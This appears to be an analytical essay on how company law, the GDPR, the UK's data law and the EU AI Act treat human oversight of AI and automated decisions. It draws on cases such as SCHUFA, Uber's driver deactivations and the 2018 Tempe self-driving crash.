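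It is less clear how far an AI counts as help. Courts have set special rules for directors who use outside experts, but never for directors who use calculators or computers. In the German case *Ision*, the directors had relied on a lawyer who also sat on the company's supervisory board, and his plan for raising capital turned out to be illegal. The court held that they should have checked whether his advice was plausible. *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, reports that German-language scholars want boards to treat AI output similarly, by choosing the system carefully, giving it a clear task, checking that its answers are plausible and making their own assessment. Checking plausibility can be harder with AI, because directors can question a lawyer about the reasoning, whereas an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

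Another hard case is a board that could overrule the AI but never does. In *Smart Companies*, Kindylidi (2020) describes a board that normally follows an AI's suggestions, out of trust or because the company's constitution requires it to, and departs from them only if they seem faulty or unfair. She still considers the final decision to be the board's. Under Langenbucher's word "effectively", a court could look past the board's formal power to refuse, though years of agreement alone wouldn't settle whether the board had handed over its decisions.

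### Should directors have to show that they engaged?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, would make the protection depend more on how directors use AI. They argue that courts can justify deferring to a board only if AI informs the board's judgment and doesn't replace it. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but they expect its requirements for oversight and documentation to influence what courts look for. A board might keep records of its discussions, set out what to do when the AI gives a strange answer, and note when directors disagreed with the AI.

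Montagnani and Passador also extend the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to put the company's interests first, to the use of AI. In a Delaware case about the food company Del Monte, the court criticised directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest. An AI's supplier can also have its own interests. If one of the bicycle maker's directors owned shares in the seller of its forecasting software, they would want that director to disclose the shareholding.

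It is unclear how far they want to change the law. In their working paper, they say they are neither proposing new duties nor weakening the business judgment rule (BJR). Yet in a blog post quoted by Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, they propose a "BJR 2.0" that protects "only" directors who engage critically with AI tools, demand traceability and document why they relied on them. Under that version, directors who thought hard about the AI's advice but kept no record of why they relied on it could lose their protection.

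One objection, suggested by Langenbucher's AlphaFold example, is that directors can make a sensible decision if they know how often a system is right, even if they have no idea how it works. Montagnani and Passador don't expect directors to become programmers, but they worry about judgments that rest on systems directors "neither understand nor supervise". The disagreement is much larger if understanding a system means being able to explain each answer, rather than knowing the system's record and limits, because boards would then have to avoid some of the most accurate systems.

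Written records are also easy to produce without much thought. Montagnani and Passador recognise this danger and borrow the scholar Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification". A company secretary could ask the AI itself to write a convincing page on why the board had relied on it. Minutes would be better evidence if they showed that the directors wrote down their own estimates before seeing the AI's, or asked how accurate its past forecasts were.

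### Could directors have a duty to use AI?

The business judgment rule protects only informed decisions, so a board that ignores a good source of information may lose that protection. In 2017 Möslein thought a duty to use AI would be hard to establish, because the systems were expensive, few boards used them and their predictions were not always better than people's. He expected this to change as AI became standard.

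*AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) describes a coming "AI judgment rule", under which directors would have to make some use of AI to count as reasonably informed. Courts might expect a board to compare its strategy with an AI's predictions, or even to use AI to correct for well-known human biases. Directors could still weigh the cost of more information against its value, but they would find it harder to justify not using AI as it became cheaper and more accurate. The law firm Freshfields reports a growing view that directors in industries where AI has become standard could breach their duties by not using it, if they decide on worse information as a result.

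The evidence that AI would improve board decisions is thin. Helleringer and Möslein cite Coca-Cola's own report of a 189 per cent increase in sales from marketing based on data and AI. That figure concerns advertising, where a firm can test thousands of variations and soon see which ones sell. A board decides whether to buy a competitor perhaps once in ten years, so it has far fewer results to learn from.

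Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge such limits. Predictions are useful when plenty of relevant past data exists, but much less so when a board faces an unprecedented political crisis. Even in executive hiring, they write, about 70 per cent of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. They also warn about invented facts and over-reliance on AI advice, especially about numbers. The proposed duty would therefore make most sense for questions that AI has a record of answering well.

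Mertens's main objection in 2023 was cost, but that objection is weaker now that a director can consult a chatbot for very little money. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a Swiss board chair who runs the board's papers through ChatGPT before meetings to generate questions and options. But those papers may contain takeover plans or details of a lawsuit, and Bana and Julka warn that boards need to know how such tools store and process confidential information. Setting up a secure system to protect that information costs more than a chatbot subscription.

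A duty to consult AI could also put pressure on directors to follow its advice. If the bicycle maker's board rejects the advice and loses money, the shareholders can show the court a written warning that the directors ignored, whereas directors who lost money by following the advice could cite it in their defence. Agreeing with the AI would then be the safest choice for each director personally, even one who had information the AI lacked. And if rival companies all consulted the same model, they could all make the same mistake. Courts could reduce the pressure on directors by protecting those who reject an AI's advice for good reasons as fully as those who accept it.

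## What does the law count as human control?

Laws that restrict automated decisions must distinguish decisions that a person makes with a machine's help from those the machine makes. Courts and regulators in the EU and the UK ask whether the person had any real influence on the outcome, which is a question about the effective level. They have largely rejected the simpler, formal test of whether a person signed. The EU's AI Act instead mostly regulates what overseers must be able to do and leaves open how well they do it. Unlike the rules for company directors, these laws protect the people a decision affects, such as loan applicants.

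### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 does not cover the bicycle maker's tyre orders, because they are not decisions about a person, but it could cover software that rejected the company's job applicants.

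Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a "right", but it applies even if nobody invokes it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In these cases the GDPR permits autonomous decisions about people, but an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the decision.

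A bank could try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal, then arguing that a human took part. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 by advising that human involvement must be meaningful. On that reading, the refusals would still be solely automated, because an employee who confirms every one has no effect on the outcome.

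### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

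A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after considering each of the three conditions of Article 22.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but it covers measures that significantly affect a person. The judges found it broad enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay.
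2. The decision must be solely automated. Software produced the score from personal data, so the judges had no difficulty with this condition.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

Producing a score is therefore itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. SCHUFA may then produce the score only if one of the article's exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

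The judges also explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Splitting the work between two companies would then have left her without the protection that Article 22 was meant to give.

This is a test of the effective level. Formally, SCHUFA advised and the bank decided, but the judges looked at what usually happened after a low score. The same reasoning would apply to the hospital that admits every patient with a risk score above 60, a case that the AMA's classification by output can easily miss.

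But the test depends on good evidence of reliance, and the CJEU had little. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of the scores as strongly influencing decisions. Even if a bank refused 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, that alone would not show that its staff had stopped reading the files. The judgment also sets no threshold, so it is unclear what would follow if the bank refused 70.

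Another awkward result is that an agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a decision if the bank always follows it, but only information if the bank weighs it against payslips and an interview. The agency may not know which of these a bank does. That is a real burden on the agency, but the alternative was to leave the applicant, who knew even less, to find out.

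### Later rulings and a large fine

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the decision was made. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

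The largest test of Article 22 so far concerns the taxi app Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that Uber has ended the practice and appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

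Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments preferred to keep the prohibition. An April 2026 compromise would only clarify the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a person could have made it instead (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). This matters a good deal to lenders, because a loan officer could nearly always have made the decision. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

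### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK statute therefore includes a test that EU authorities had put in guidelines.

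The consequences of failing the test are milder, though. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as describing the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank with a careless reviewer faces less legal risk than a German one, because it can admit that the decision is automated and offer the applicant a way to challenge it.

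The Act also requires whoever applies the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour or circumstances. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, imposes the same duty but covers only decisions with adverse effects. The ICO says the duty exists because reviewers often find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

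The regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), sets out what a reviewer needs. For every decision, the reviewer should carry out the review while it can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The draft's examples and explanations can be grouped by what the person does.

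| What the person does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Designs or builds the system | No, because this happens long before any decision about an individual |
| Enters the data that the system evaluates | No |
| Spot-checks some decisions | Not for the decisions that nobody checks |
| Looks at a credit limit only if the customer challenges it | No |
| Reads an employee's clocking-in record, then decides whether to issue a warning | Yes |

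Most forms of on-the-loop supervision fail this test. If the Utah acne pilot took place in Britain, its prescriptions would count as solely automated once physicians switched to reviewing them afterwards. Rao's test would also class the system as autonomous from that point. The ICO and Rao disagree about simple rules. In the ICO's view, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and the till applies it. Under Rao's test, even a crude rule is autonomous if nobody checks it. The ICO's distinction depends on whether the system evaluates something about the person, so a lender can't avoid the law on automated decisions by describing its cut-off score as a rule that a manager chose.

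An inspector can easily check some of the ICO's criteria on paper, using a job description to see whether the reviewer has authority and a training record to see whether they took a course. "Actual impact on the outcome" is harder to establish, since how often a reviewer agrees with the AI doesn't show how carefully they review. The ICO wants organisations to record how a human was involved, but these records can contain little useful information. An inspector would learn more by testing whether reviewers catch known errors.

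Organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The criteria could still change, because in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't depend on whether a decision is solely automated. It imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, whether they advise a person or act alone. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

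- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The two confirmations are less reliable than they seem if both people look at the same blurred image.

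Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since AI training did not stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias also depends on the workplace. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a bank from giving its staff 400 files a day.

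A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article states what share of errors the overseers have to catch. The Act is meant to make oversight effective, but under these two articles an inspector could mostly check formalities, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the manual is clear and whether someone has permission to press the button.

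These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but a July 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 and other laws, such as those against discrimination.

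### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required the human role to be meaningful. All of them rest on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that experiments mostly show they can't.

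Green also argues that the rules do harm by legitimising flawed systems. A government that wants to use unreliable software to predict crime or detect benefit fraud can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. This promise makes the software easier to introduce and shifts attention from whether it works to whether someone oversees it. When the software fails, the agency and the developer can both blame the official.

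Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Several scholars accept much of the evidence but defend oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on it, and the right intentions. A loan officer with 30 seconds per file lacks adequate knowledge, and one whose bonus depends on speed may lack the right intentions. On this view, many of the failures come from badly designed jobs. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux proposes designing institutions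 on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as constitutions are designed on the assumption that politicians will.

These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. They weaken the claim about legitimacy much less, since an agency can promise oversight without meeting any of the four conditions. Testing before deployment would address both claims. If a benefits office wants caseworkers to check software that flags possible fraud, it could first test the caseworkers on old cases with known outcomes. If their review added more errors than it removed, the office couldn't honestly offer it as a safeguard. The office could then give caseworkers more time or better evidence and test them again, improve the software, or abandon the software.

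The office would have to repeat such a test, because caseworkers may become less careful after two years in the job. Requiring proof could also keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would help, even though nobody ever tested those officials. Comparing the new arrangement with the old one would be fairer than demanding that oversight catch nearly every mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

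In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts concentrated on human error.

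On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in November 2019.

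The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it did detect an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Some months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked what they were doing.

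So far this fits Elish's account closely. But Vasquez had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

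Criminal liability, by contrast, fell on Vasquez alone. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez therefore only partly fits the description of someone blamed for a machine beyond their control, because she could have braked at any time and had a duty to watch. Elish's idea explains who was punished better than it explains the crash. Investigators found that several of Uber's decisions had made operator inattention more likely and more dangerous, yet only Vasquez has been convicted. She also had most of what a formal test of human control would require, including a brake pedal, the authority to use it and instructions to pay attention.

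Data protection law offers some protection against this outcome, because the GDPR places its duties on the organisation that decides how to use personal data. The Dutch authority fined Uber over the suspended drivers and could not have fined an employee instead. Likewise, a bank remains answerable under Article 22 for its software's refusals even if it appoints a loan officer to confirm them. The GDPR does not determine whether the officer keeps their job after a scandal, which depends on employment law and the bank.
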